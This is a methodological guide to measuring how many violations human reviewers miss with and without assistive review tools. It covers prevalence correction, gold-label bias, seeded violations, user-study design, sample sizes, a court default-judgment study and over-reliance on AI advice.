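Dobi and colleagues warn about the case where the true prevalence is 0.1% and the false positive rate f is also 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating posts and 999,000 are of acceptable ones. A labeller with 90% sensitivity finds 900 of the violating views and wrongly marks 999 acceptable ones as violations. About half of the measured violations are therefore false, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure, even though the labeller gets 99.9% of acceptable posts right.

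An evaluator who knows r and f can undo the error with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It estimates r and f from a calibration set, whose items have known true labels.

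f is hard to estimate precisely enough when violations are rare. By the rule of three, a labeller that makes no mistakes on 3,000 acceptable items could still have an f of 0.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar, and checked it against 164 pairs with known answers. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar, so its true f could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. An f in that range may be tolerable when measuring something common, but if only 0.1% of items were violations, false positives would far outnumber real violations.

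The correction can even produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the researchers had only three labels for estimating the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a related problem with weak labellers. If r is only slightly larger than f, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in either estimate change the corrected rate greatly.

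A labeller that misses most violations may flag none, which leaves no count to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge monitoring agents that handled transactions caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. By a rough calculation, if such a judge flagged 10% of items, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%. The judge in the study flagged nothing in one data set, but that was not evidence that defects were rare.

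Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It estimates r and f by having people label a random part of the same daily sample, because a convenient set of test posts may be easier to label than the posts users see. When violations are rare, labelling errors mostly push the estimate up, so experts check the posts that affect it most before anyone accepts a sudden rise as real.

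Comparing assisted with unaided review removes only part of the problem. If r and f are the same for both, the false positives cancel out and the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (r − f), which makes it too small but leaves the sign right. But a tool may change which violations get through, and the remaining ones may be harder for the labeller to detect, so r may differ between the two. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore corrects each side separately. In its example, which compares language model behaviour under two conditions, the corrected difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, so the researchers could not tell which condition had the higher rate, even after checking the scorer on 288 items.

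### Where gold labels come from

All these methods depend on someone knowing the right answer. The experts who set gold labels usually judge each item separately, then take a majority vote or discuss their disagreements. At Pinterest, where policy experts label the gold set, a majority vote of three trained reviewers agreed with the experts more often than a single trained reviewer did. The majority vote caught about 3 percentage points more violations and had a false positive rate 1 to 2 points lower.

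Experts disagree more than one might expect. Grossman and Cormack write that if one expert reviewed an entire document collection and was scored against a second expert's judgements, the first would get about 65% recall and 65% precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on both. A reviewer with a measured sensitivity of 65% may therefore be missing about a third of the violations, or may disagree with the labeller about what counts as one. Grossman and Cormack trust recall for comparing methods under the same conditions, but not as an exact measure of a particular review.

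Auditors' mistakes can make the sensitivity estimate too low or too high. Suppose an auditor checks all 9,730 cleared items in the earlier example, finds the 30 real misses, and also wrongly calls 1% of the acceptable items violations. That adds 97 false misses, and the estimated sensitivity falls from 70% to 36%. If the auditor instead made no false alarms but overlooked half of the real misses, the estimate would rise from 70% to 82%.

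The second problem occurs in cervical screening. Most US laboratories that re-read negative slides report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies find about 80%. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, attribute the gap to the second reading. An earlier trial had found that re-reading caught only 30% of missed slides at the lowest threshold of abnormality, and none at higher thresholds.

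Their solution was to measure the second reader as well. At the McGill University Health Center in Montreal, a screener looked quickly at each of 51,792 smears, usually for 45 to 90 seconds. A different screener then examined the slide in full without knowing the result. The abnormal slides that the full examination caught showed how often the quick look missed one. If the quick look caught only half of them, it presumably also caught only half of the slides that the full examination missed, so the laboratory would double its estimate of the full examination's miss rate. After this correction, sensitivity was 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next. The true figures may be lower, because the calculation assumes that the two screeners' mistakes are unrelated. If some slides are hard for everyone, both screeners will miss them.

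The same problem arises when the labels depend on the tool. If the tool's own verdicts are the gold labels, any violation it clears counts as acceptable, so its missed-violation rate is zero by definition. Asking people to check the verdicts only partly solves this. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels and moved strongly towards them. The researchers then scored the model against those workers' labels. For some labels, its F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) was as much as 0.56 higher than against labels from people who hadn't seen the suggestions. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller where the rule is clear.

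Labellers who see the tool's decisions may undercount misses. Suppose a tool and its reviewers miss 30 of 100 violations, and labellers who see that the tool cleared those 30 items agree with it on 20. The gold set then contains 80 violations, of which the reviewers missed ten, so the missed-violation rate looks like 12.5% instead of 30%. An unaided reviewer who caught some of the 20 mislabelled violations would appear to have raised false alarms.

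Labellers should therefore not see the tool's output or the reviewer's decision. Grossman and Cormack compare people who see earlier decisions to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict.

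An AI labeller can miss the same violations as the tool even without seeing its output, especially if both use the same underlying model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a test for this problem in software security, where one AI system writes code and another checks it. The test takes the checker's miss rate on flaws the first system introduced and divides it by the checker's miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio above 1 means the two systems tend to fail on the same things. Ghanem has not yet tried the test, but an evaluator could similarly compare an AI labeller's miss rate on violations the tool missed with its miss rate on other violations.

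### Seeded violations

A seeded violation is a known violation that the evaluator places among ordinary items to see whether reviewers catch it. If reviewers catch 88 out of 100, their sensitivity to seeded violations is 88%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 94%. Getting a similarly narrow interval from a random audit could take thousands of checks.

Many airports' X-ray systems routinely project a stored image of a weapon or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener then finds out whether they caught it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at a European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

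The fakes are not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. If the fakes are easier to spot than real threats, the 88% is too high. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. The researchers did not measure the size of either effect, but they think the system still serves its purpose.

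Seeded violations can also test the auditors. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, reports that at least two laboratories put known positive slides among those due for a rapid second reading, to see whether the second reading worked. Seeding an audit this way gives a direct estimate of how many missed violations the auditor also overlooks.

The main weakness of seeded violations is that they only measure sensitivity to the kinds of violation someone thought to plant. If they are copied from violations the tool caught last year, assisted reviewers will look better than they are. Violations found in random audits are a better source. Each seeded violation also has to pass through the tool like any other item, so that reviewers see whatever flag or explanation the tool would normally produce. Adding many seeded violations makes violations more common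 than usual, which may make reviewers more alert. Someone also has to remove the seeded violations afterwards, since a security flaw that reviewers miss could otherwise end up in the live product.

### Sampling discarded documents in court cases

In large lawsuits, each side has to search its own files and hand over the relevant documents. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) sets out a method for checking what the search missed. A party that uses a review tool draws random samples of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that a person had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the tool had discarded before anyone read them. An expert reviews all 3,000 together, without knowing which group each came from.

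Here is how the calculation might go for a collection of a million documents, with invented numbers:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 40,000 | 500 | 400 | 32,000 |
| Cleared by a person | 60,000 | 500 | 25 | 3,000 |
| Discarded by the tool | 900,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 7,200 |

Estimated recall is 32,000 / (32,000 + 3,000 + 7,200), or 76%. The method also separates the tool's misses from the reviewers' misses, which an overall figure would not do. Only 0.8% of the discarded documents are relevant, but they account for most of the misses. The estimate is still rough, because with the uncertainty about those 16 documents alone, recall could be anywhere from about 69% to 82%.

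Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but is not a pass mark. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents contain anything important or new. A later order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), uses a similar blind review and calls for a margin of error of 3 percentage points on recall. But it limits the sample of documents marked irrelevant to 2,500, so a party might not achieve that margin.

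Neither method counts documents that a keyword search removed before the review began, since both orders treat the starting collection as complete. If keywords had already removed 30% of the relevant documents in the example, recall for the whole process would be 53%. Content moderation has a similar gap when reviewers see only posts that users report, because auditing the posts that reviewers clear would not find violations that nobody reported.

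### Appeals, reverted changes and later incidents

Organisations often judge review quality from records they already have, because that costs much less than an audit. Appeals are a poor guide to misses. They reveal false alarms, because people mostly appeal when a decision goes against them. Someone whose harmful post stays up has no reason to appeal. Other users may report the post, but Dobi and colleagues found that confirmed reports were only weakly correlated with prevalence. Many people don't report harmful content, and some look for it.

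Software engineers sometimes revert a change, meaning they undo it after it has become part of the codebase. Reverts and later incidents can point to real misses, but only to defects that someone noticed and traced to a particular change. Engineers also revert changes for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen. A tool that helps reviewers catch obvious bugs could lower the revert rate while subtle security flaws go unnoticed for years.

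A serious incident does not prove that the reviewer made a mistake. In *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) matched Polish screening records to the national cancer registry to find women with a negative smear up to 42 months before a diagnosis of cervical cancer. Three experienced pathologists re-read the slides. The researchers mixed in two other slides for each one under investigation, so that the pathologists couldn't assume that every slide came before a cancer. Some of the slides under investigation contained no abnormal cells, so the original screener had nothing to find. Similarly, a cancer that appears between two rounds of screening does not prove that the earlier round missed it. Waiting for incidents is also slow, and a review tool may change several times in 42 months.

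Managers might also look at how often each reviewer flags something, on the theory that someone who rarely flags anything must be missing violations. Renshaw and colleagues tested this at McGill. When the laboratory's overall sensitivity was 85%, the share of slides that screeners called abnormal correlated strongly with their individual sensitivity (0.83). The correlation fell to 0.28 in the following period, when overall sensitivity was 88%. It disappeared among a subset of screeners chosen so that their combined sensitivity was 95%. These groups had only 11 to 15 screeners, and choosing the best performers leaves less variation to explain. Still, it seems that a low flag rate can help identify a reviewer who is doing badly, but flag rates can't show whether a tool has made good reviewers better.

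## How is a controlled user study of a review tool designed?

In a controlled user study, reviewers judge items that already have gold labels, and a random draw decides which reviews they do with the tool. If the reviews done with and without the tool differ in no other way, a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the tool. In a badly designed study, something else differs too. For example, if every reviewer does the assisted session last, any improvement from what they learned in the first session will look like an effect of the tool.

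### Choosing the conditions

Most studies need to compare reviewers' work with and without the tool. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers tools that mark suspicious areas in medical images, recommends comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who read in the usual way. For a tool intended as a second reader, it also allows comparing a clinician who has the tool with two clinicians.

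Unaided reviewers should have everything the assisted reviewers have except the tool. If the assisted group gets AI recommendations, a new checklist, and a better document viewer, the study measures the combined effect of all three.

Extra conditions can help show which part of a tool matters. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through descriptions of medical emergencies with no AI support, with an AI summary of the information, or with a summary and a recommendation. The recommendation version multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.8 compared with no support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that means about 81%. The summary alone multiplied the odds by 1.26, which could be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two AI versions was also inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish that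 the recommendation made the difference.

Tool-alone review is the condition that takes the least effort, since it only requires running the tool on the same items. It's less straightforward when the tool's advice leaves room for several decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) handled this by sampling decisions by unaided clinicians that happened to agree with the AI, and used the quality of those decisions to estimate what always following the advice would achieve.

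### Different people or the same people

The simplest design puts different people in each condition. Yu, Cogo and colleagues, in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, used this design with 48 participants who reviewed code changes containing known defects. One group had Gherald, a tool that shows how experienced a change's author is and how often the affected files have had bugs. That group found a larger share of the defects and found them faster, but the difference in speed could have been due to chance.

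When each participant works in only one condition, nobody can carry habits from one condition into the other. But people differ a lot in skill, and a few strong reviewers in one group can outweigh the tool's effect. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk by matching each participant without Gherald to someone with similar experience who had it, and giving both the same code changes.

If the same people work in both conditions, each reviewer acts as their own comparison. There are several ways to arrange this:

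- **Crossover.** Everyone reviews every item twice, in sessions some weeks apart. In the first session, each reviewer has the tool for half of the items, and in the second session for the other half.
- **Sequential review.** The reviewer judges an item alone, then sees the tool's output and can change the answer.
- **Split items.** Each reviewer does some items with the tool and different items without it, so nobody sees an item twice.

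Sequential review is quick and resembles how people use a tool as a second reader. But the reviewer also gets a second look at the item, which might improve the answer even without the tool. Reviewers may also put less effort into a first answer that they know they can revise. To discourage this, the FDA suggests keeping a random share of items unaided and telling the reviewer which ones only after the first answer. Sequential review also can't show that a tool saves time, because every assisted review includes an unaided one.

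*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) split the items. Fifteen readers each analysed nine cases: three unaided, three with the general-purpose model DeepSeek, and three with a specialised tool called ClinGeX. The allocation resembled a Latin square, an arrangement in which every set of cases appears once in every condition. For three of the readers it could look like this:

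| | Cases 1–3 | Cases 4–6 | Cases 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Unaided | DeepSeek | ClinGeX |
| Reader B | DeepSeek | ClinGeX | Unaided |
| Reader C | ClinGeX | Unaided | DeepSeek |

Each of the 45 cases got one review in each condition, so no condition ended up with the easy cases.

### Order and memory

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of violations unaided and 75% with the tool, and practice adds 6 points to whichever session comes second. If everyone works unaided first, the results are 70% unaided and 81% with the tool, so the measured gain is 11 points, more than double the real gain of 5. If half the reviewers start with the tool instead, the averages are 73% unaided and 78% with the tool, which gives the correct 5-point difference.

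Balancing the order of conditions only works if practice helps reviewers equally in both. A tool may teach people where to look, as Wang and Baiocchi's point about repeated exposure implies. Reviewers who used the tool first would then do better in their unaided session, and the study would understate the tool's effect. When that seems likely, it's safer to use different people in each condition.

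A reviewer who sees an item twice may also remember it. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, looked at 110 published radiology experiments, 68 of which were open to this problem. In 15 of the 68, at least one condition came at the same point in the order for every reader. The median gap between viewings was 14 days. A systematic review of more recent studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found gaps from one week to six months.

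The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same images, and an experiment that Haygood and colleagues cite found no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. A day or two is clearly too short. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists ten chest X-rays without mentioning a memory test. Typically about 35 hours later, they showed them 12 more, six of which were new X-rays of patients from the first set. The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered half of the repeated patients. They also said they remembered 20% of the patients they had never seen, so some of the 50% was probably guesswork. A court filing with names and a story may be easier to remember than an X-ray. For text, splitting the items so that no reviewer sees the same one twice is probably better.

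### Participants, training and working conditions

The participants should resemble the people who will use the tool, but they often don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI advice, found that most of the studies used novices and about a third simulated the AI instead of using a real system. Novices may gain more from a tool than experts do, but they may also be worse at spotting its mistakes, so it isn't clear whether testing on novices makes a tool look better or worse than it is.

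Both groups need the same training in the rule under review. Otherwise the effect of a better explanation may look like an effect of the tool. Assisted reviewers also need to know what the tool can and can't detect, and everyone should practise on items that don't appear in the test.

Incentives are harder to get right. Participants know that no patient or defendant will suffer from their mistakes, and the FDA lists this as a possible source of bias. A flat fee also gives them a reason to finish quickly, which may make them more willing to accept the tool's recommendations. Paying partly for accuracy can help if the payment reflects how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

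Tired reviewers make more mistakes, so long sessions can distort the results too. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* gave each participant only four articles, because pilot tests had shown the task took a long time. The genomic study spread its nine cases over two weeks.

Time limits should match those of the real job. If the limit varies between items, the analysis has to account for the variation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, for example, measured the time taken for each answer as a percentage of the time allowed for that emergency.

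A pilot can also show whether the items are too hard. When Yu and colleagues piloted their seven code changes with 20 graduate students, none of the students found the defects in three of the changes. An item that everyone gets wrong or everyone gets right can't reveal a difference between conditions. The researchers kept the three changes for variety but didn't give them to participants with less than a year of development or Java experience.

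### Scoring without knowing the condition

If reviewers only choose between "violation" and "acceptable", a computer can compare their answers with the gold labels. Written answers need a person to score them. In a code review study, for example, the scorer has to decide whether the comment "this condition looks incomplete" describes the known defect. A scorer who hopes the tool works may be more generous to the assisted group.

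Scorers should not know which condition an answer came from. Hiding the condition's name may not be enough, since assisted reviewers may repeat the tool's phrases. A form with fixed fields, such as line number and defect type, reveals less about the condition than free text. The scoring rules must also be final before anyone sees the results. The FDA adds that the people who set the gold labels should not take part as reviewers.

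### Why repeated reviews count for less

In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 clinicians made 800 paired assessments of 192 people, with and without AI assistance. Treating these 800 pairs as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Each clinician made about 25 paired assessments on average, and one who distrusts the AI will show little benefit in all of them. Similarly, a patient with unusual symptoms may mislead every clinician who assesses them.

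If each reviewer stays in one condition, the design effect is a common approximation for the information lost by collecting several reviews from the same person. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of reviews per person and ρ is the correlation between two reviews by the same person. With 20 reviews each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 600 reviews contain about as much information as 207 independent ones.

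A mixed model deals with this by giving every reviewer and every item its own adjustment. For a right-or-wrong answer, a simple version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × assisted + reviewer + item

"Assisted" is 1 with the tool and 0 without it, so β₁ measures the tool's effect. The reviewer term is higher for reviewers who generally do well, and the item term is higher for easy items. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes both terms in all its mixed models, and the sepsis study also accounted for both. One model in the laryngeal study also lets the effect of assistance vary between readers.

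The laryngeal study's main method was a two-way bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by rerunning the analysis on reshuffled data:

1. Draw 32 readers at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 192 patients from the original 192 in the same way.
3. Weight each assessment by the number of times its reader came up multiplied by the number of times its patient did. If the reader came up twice and the patient three times, the assessment counts six times.
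4. Calculate the difference between assisted and unaided review, always keeping the two halves of a pair together.
5. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the differences give the interval.

Radiology researchers have a standard approach called multi-reader multi-case analysis. In its fully crossed form, every reader reviews every case in every condition, which extracts the most evidence from a given number of cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a widely used model for it, named after Obuchowski and Rockette:

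θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

θ̂ᵢⱼ is how well reader j performed in condition i. μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of the condition, and Rⱼ is the reader's general skill. (τR)ᵢⱼ allows the condition to affect some readers more than others. The error εᵢⱼ is correlated between readers, because they all see the same cases.

When the analyst subtracts each reader's unaided score from their assisted score, general skill cancels out. With J readers, the variance of the average difference is then:

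(2 / J) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (J − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

The two σ² terms are the variances of (τR) and ε. Cov₁ is the covariance of the errors for one reader in both conditions, Cov₂ for two readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ for two readers in different conditions. As the number of readers J grows, the variance of the difference between conditions approaches 2 × (Cov₂ − Cov₃), which reflects the particular cases in the study. Adding cases can reduce that part, but recruiting more readers can't.

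If a study's analysis accounts for variation among cases but not among readers, it can't show whether the tool would help other readers. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) tested a fracture-detection tool with three readers and 116 examinations, and its intervals describe only how the result might change if the same three readers reviewed different examinations.

### How many violations the study needs

A study of missed violations gets its evidence from violations, so the acceptable items hardly count towards its size. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of violations unaided, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 90%. The number of reviewed violations needed in each condition is:

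n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 1.960 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive result, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.9, this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200. The same formula gives 2,046 scans per group for the study in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025), which was designed to detect a change from 14.3% to 17.5% in the share of certain scans that led to a woman being called back.

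If only 2% of items are violations, finding 200 of them takes about 10,000 items in each condition. At four minutes per item, that's more than 650 hours of reviewing, twice over. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect:

| Rise in sensitivity | Violations per condition | Items at 2% prevalence | Items if 20% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 95% | 73 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 80% to 90% | 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
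| 80% to 85% | 900 | 45,000 | 4,500 |

Most studies add extra violations to reduce the sample they need. However, results from the same reviewer tend to be correlated, which increases the required sample. If each reviewer sees ten violations and this correlation (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the requirement from 200 observations to about 380. Using the same items in both conditions can lower it, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

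The formula counts reviews of violations, and several reviews can be of the same violation. Twenty reviewers who each judge the same ten violations also produce 200 reviews. But a study with only ten distinct violations provides little evidence of how the tool would perform on others.

Adding violations has some of the same drawbacks as seeding them in ordinary work. It may make reviewers more alert, which the FDA calls context bias. The FDA also advises against choosing extra cases according to how the tool performed on them. Adding mostly difficult violations will exaggerate the tool's benefit if it helps most with those. The study should also exclude items that the developers used to build the tool.

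### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study of a review tool can measure accuracy, sensitivity, false alarms, time and confidence, for several kinds of violation and several groups of reviewers. At the usual 5% level, 14 independent tests of a useless tool have about a 51% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. An evaluator who chooses the main outcome after seeing the results can nearly always find something to report.

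The FDA asks for a written plan that names the main outcome, the statistical test, what would count as success, and the reasons for the numbers of cases and readers. The plan should also cover what to do if the preferred method doesn't work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, for example, started with adjustments for both participants and emergencies, then dropped one of them from its accuracy models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on how well people oversee a language model, registered a mixed model in advance, along with the conditions for switching to a simpler one.

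Evaluators also have to decide early whether their statistical tests should be able to detect harm. Yu and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect only an improvement. These tests make a benefit easier to detect, but they can't distinguish a tool that has no effect from one that makes review worse.

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* reports shorter reading times and no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. The lack of a significant change doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same. To claim that accuracy was no worse, researchers need to choose a non-inferiority margin in advance.

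### The default-judgment study

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt collection cases with or without the Default Assistant. Everyone first attended 80 minutes of training that the researchers designed with one of the court's attorneys. The training included real examples, practice reviews and printed reference material. The two groups then worked in separate rooms, and neither knew what the other had.

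Each participant got 12 random cases from a set of 168 that the researchers hadn't used to develop the tool. For each case, they decided whether it met each of seven legal requirements. Both groups used the same website, with the same checklist and a ten-minute countdown. The assisted group also saw the tool's recommendations and citations, along with two facts about the debt that the AI had extracted. When the countdown ended, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Participants received a $100 gift card and dinner, regardless of how well they did.

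The main analysis compares 204 assisted reviews with 204 unaided reviews. With the tool, average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and time per requirement was 12.8 seconds (25.9%) lower. Participants were also slightly more confident with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

The number of defects caught below comes from multiplying the published rates by the number of defects:

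| Requirement | Defects | Caught unaided | Caught assisted | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy assisted | Accuracy of tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and filing deadline | 32 | 29 | 31 | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 88% | 93% | 92% |
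| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Total or average | 89 | 67 | 75 | 88% | 94% | 93% |

Participants saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on requirements where they had to search many pages for a particular fact. This fits the idea that a tool saves the most time when checking an answer is faster than finding it.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that assisted participants raised about 77 false alarms, compared with 145 for unaided participants, while misses fell only from 22 to 14. This is valuable because each false alarm could delay a valid claim. But the researchers built the tool because courts were approving defective cases, and the evidence that it helps with those is much weaker. Someone who marked every requirement in every case as satisfied would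 have scored about 94%, the same as the assisted participants, without catching any defects.

Assisted participants were slightly more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, though the advantage could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many defects the tool alone would have missed, so it can't show whether the human reviewers made the process safer.

About 100 of the tool's 1,428 recommendations were wrong, and participants rejected most of those. Judging by how unaided participants handled the same cases, people over-relied on the tool somewhat for several of the requirements, but the mistakes it helped them fix outweighed this.

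### How far to trust the result

The study contained too few defects to measure missed violations well. Even before allowing for clustering, 89 defects per condition were only enough to detect a rise in sensitivity from 75% to about 90%. The observed rise was smaller, from 75% to 84%, and six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement. Only 11 reviews per condition involved a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Unaided participants caught eight of these defects, and assisted participants caught nine.

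Removing a few cases can even reverse a finding. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, analysed 217 reviews per condition. Assisted participants caught 13 of the 17 defects in the balance owed, one fewer than unaided participants. After the researchers removed some cases, assisted participants caught 12 of 14 and unaided participants caught 11. The time saving stayed at 25.9% and the accuracy gain moved from 4.9 to 5.3 points, so those two results look much more stable.

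The ten-minute limit is another difference from the court, where attorneys have about four minutes. Unaided participants spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, or nearly six minutes per case. Participants with the tool still needed more than four minutes per case. Under the court's time pressure, unaided reviewers might miss more, which would increase the tool's advantage. But if both groups used all the available time, the tool would no longer save time. Rushed reviewers might also accept recommendations without opening the cited pages, and we can't tell from the study how often that would happen.

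Marking unfinished answers as satisfied makes the results harder to interpret. About 94% of the requirements were satisfied, so an unfinished answer was usually scored as correct, but it counted as a miss if there was a defect. If unaided participants ran out of time more often, the rule would have raised their accuracy and lowered their sensitivity. The averages suggest that most reviews ended before the time limit, but the paper doesn't report how many reached it.

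The participants were also new to the work, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. Experienced staff might gain less from the tool, or they might be better at catching its mistakes. Law students are a defensible choice, because many become clerks and the court is considering giving this work to clerks. But the students without the tool behaved very differently from the court. They caught most of the defects and raised many false alarms, while the court had granted judgment in every one of these cases. The checklist may partly explain the difference, since the court's standard procedure doesn't include it. Introducing the checklist alone might therefore improve the court's reviews, but the study had no condition to test that.

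Finally, the analysis pairs reviews of the same case, but the paper doesn't mention any adjustment for repeated reviews by the same person. It also doesn't mention a plan registered in advance, or explain why the analysis includes only 408 reviews when 66 people with 12 cases each should have produced 792. If the groups were equal in size, each participant contributed about six of the 408. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect would be about 2.6. The probability of seeing such a large accuracy gain by chance would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.015, and the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 10 points. Reading speed probably varies more between people, but even with a ρ of 0.5, the probability of seeing such a large time saving by chance would be about 0.001. Both results would probably remain statistically significant after a proper adjustment, which the researchers could make by fitting a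 mixed model to the data they already have.

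## Do reviewers judge better with the tool, or just follow it?

Reviewers can become more accurate just by copying a tool that is right more often than they are. That is still an improvement, but reviewers who copy will also repeat the tool's mistakes, and the organisation may be paying for human judgement that it isn't getting. To tell copying from judgement, an evaluator has to separate the items the tool gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

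### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a tool recommends "violation" or "acceptable" for each of 100 items and is right about 80 of them. A reviewer working alone would be right about 70. The items fall into four groups:

| | Unaided reviewer would be right | Unaided reviewer would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 60 items: both give the right answer | 20 items: following the tool is appropriate reliance, and rejecting its advice is under-reliance |
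| Tool wrong | 10 items: rejecting the advice is appropriate reliance, and following it is over-reliance | 10 items: both give the wrong answer |

A reviewer who relied on the tool appropriately every time would be right about 90 items, more than the reviewer or the tool would get right alone. The ten items that both get wrong don't count as over-reliance, because the reviewer would have made the same mistakes without the tool.

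The agreement rate, or how often reviewers give the same answer as the tool, measures none of this. Suppose two reviewers both start from the table above and reconsider only when the tool disagrees with them. One follows the tool on 15 of the 20 items where it could correct them and on none of the 10 where it would mislead them. The other follows it on 5 of the 20 and all of the 10. Both agree with the tool on 85 of the 100 items, but the first reviewer is right on 85 and the second on only 65, which is worse than working alone.

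Sorting items into the four groups requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided unaided. Sequential review records that directly. If different people work with and without the tool, the evaluator can only compare averages:

change in accuracy = p × (gain where the tool is right) − (1 − p) × (loss where the tool is wrong)

Here p is the share of items the tool gets right. For the second reviewer, p is 0.8, the gain is 5 items out of 80, and the loss is 10 out of 20, so accuracy changes by 5 − 10 = −5 points. The loss is a net figure, so it will understate over-reliance if a wrong recommendation sometimes makes a reviewer look again and find the right answer.

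Over-reliance is harder to measure when the tool is more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes for reviewers to follow. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes only ten mistakes in a test of 200 items. Those ten must be further divided into wrong flags and wrong clearances, because following a wrong flag causes a false alarm, while following a wrong clearance causes a missed violation.

How a tool presents its advice can affect how much people rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked the factual accuracy of AI output with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

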